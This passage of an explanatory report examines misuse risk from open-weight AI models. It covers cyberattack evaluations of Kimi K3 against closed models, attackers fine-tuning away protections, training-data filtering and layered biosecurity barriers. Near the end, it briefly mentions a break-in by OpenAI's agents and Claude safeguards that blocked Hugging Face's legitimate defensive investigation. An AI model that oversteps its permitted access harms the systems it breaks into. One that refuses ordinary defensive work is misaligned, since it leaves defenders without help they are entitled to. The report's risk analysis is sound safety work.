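The gap was widest for the most serious outcome, in which a model exploits a flaw to run arbitrary commands. The best closed models did this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did it for none. Someone who wanted a working attack of this kind would have gained much more from a closed model without safeguards than from the best open-weight model.

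Kimi K3 did better on "The Last Ones". It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights at the end of July, which would make it the first downloadable model to complete the attack, only about four months after the first closed one. Kimi K3 succeeded less often, but one success in ten may be enough for a criminal who can repeat the attack against many companies.

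The two institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting this work. An ordinary criminal who can't jailbreak a closed model might therefore already get more help from Kimi K3, even though it scored much lower.

These results support the claim that some of the most dangerous abilities reach open-weight models later than others, but they don't show how much later. AISI cautions that it can't predict from its July results whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps in ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

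### Can developers build protection into the weights?

A developer can at least find out how dangerous its model might become before publishing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. The researchers trained it further to make it as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking, and let it browse the web during the biology training. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both fields.

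This is the right kind of test, because an attacker can alter the model too. But it shows only what OpenAI's researchers could achieve with the methods of 2025. OpenAI can't take the weights back if somebody finds a better method later, so an open-weight developer needs a larger margin for error than a closed one.

Few developers appear to test so thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four standards for testing open-weight models and applies them to 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none. Developers may have run tests that these standards don't count, but the review gives little reason to think that testing before release protects the public from open-weight models in general.

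Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Anthropic's researchers thought this too inflexible for Claude, but it is useful for open-weight models because it still has an effect after somebody downloads the weights.

The main evidence for filtering training data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper by researchers at EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and other institutions. Language models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, where each step is one small adjustment of the model. Earlier protections had usually failed after a few dozen steps. Filtering did not noticeably weaken the models in other subjects.

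However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. Filtering removes what a model knows about a subject, but not its general ability to read and reason. It therefore protects less against an attacker who can find the right documents, and would probably do little to prevent hacking, because the dangerous skills there are mostly ordinary programming skills.

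Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* is less encouraging. It examines Evo 2, a model that works with genetic sequences instead of ordinary language. Evo 2's training data left out viruses that infect humans, but the researchers found that further training quickly and cheaply restored much of the missing ability. Even before that training, the model already contained useful information about such viruses.

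The results for language models and Evo 2 are compatible. A language model can't easily work out an unpublished laboratory method from unrelated text, but viruses share many genetic patterns, so a sequence model can learn about one group from another. The Evo 2 result is a reason not to rely on filtering alone, especially in biological design tools, but it doesn't show that filtering fails in chatbots.

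### Barriers outside the model

RAND's strategy, published in August 2026, assumes that attackers can get round any single protection and combines nine measures. Guerra groups these into four kinds: managing access to information and AI tools, screening orders for genetic material, detecting misuse early, and responding to attacks and identifying who carried them out. The strategy concentrates on attacks at least ten times as damaging as the COVID-19 pandemic (Guerra, *Biosecurity in the AI Era*, RAND, 2026), so it is not designed to stop a single poisoning.

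**Managed access** limits the most dangerous data and specialised tools to people with a legitimate need. Even if an attacker has an unguarded chatbot, these limits can keep the information it lacks out of its reach, which is particularly useful with a filtered model. Guerra points out that researchers already follow such rules for human genome data. Much biological data from drug companies is also private, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), and Guerra worries more about open tools and data from universities and research institutes. Restricting data that is already public would be much harder.

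In **gene synthesis screening**, a company that receives an order for DNA or RNA checks the sequence and the customer, so it can refuse a dangerous order whichever AI model helped prepare it. But the Belfer Center at Harvard notes that American rules don't bind the whole private market, so an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't check. A fixed list of dangerous sequences would also miss new organisms. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* says the best AI systems at the time of writing were far from able to design these, though that ability may be closer than it seems.

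**Early detection** is difficult when attackers run a model on their own computer, because no AI company sees their questions. They may still try several other models, contact several DNA suppliers and buy equipment elsewhere. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which summarises RAND's report, explains that these signs can form a pattern together even if each looks harmless alone. Someone has to collect the signs in one place to see that pattern, and no company can do that by itself.

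**Response and attribution** matter most against governments. Guerra says that model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but won't slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. Such a state might hold back if it expected others to contain the outbreak quickly and work out who was responsible. That expectation would do less to deter someone who wants to be known for the attack or doesn't expect to survive it. The Belfer Center criticises current outbreak detection as too reactive.

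Suppose model safeguards stop 80% of attackers, screening stops half of the rest, and early detection stops 30% of those who remain. Then 7% get through. If every attacker switches to an unguarded open-weight model, 35% get through. That is five times as many, but screening and early detection still stop about two-thirds of attackers.

But the barriers may not be independent. One risk Guerra describes is that AI could help people evade the controls on materials, and SecureBio tests models for this. If an unguarded model made screening effective against only 20% of attackers, 56% would get through in the same example. Better screening therefore can't fully replace safeguards on the models.

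*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends bug bounties and classifiers for biological design tools as complements to better disease surveillance and stronger enforcement of existing rules on materials. It also proposes that companies check audit logs before making DNA. Someone who designed a sequence at home with a model without safeguards might have no trustworthy log to show, which could prompt the company to look more closely.

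Hacking has no equivalent of a DNA supplier, so fewer barriers remain once an attacker has a capable model. Defenders have to rely on fixing flaws and monitoring their networks, and some need open-weight models to do it. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on Claude models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, partly because defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'. Under a ban, defenders would lack such tools in an emergency unless developers of closed models could quickly approve those defenders for less restricted access.
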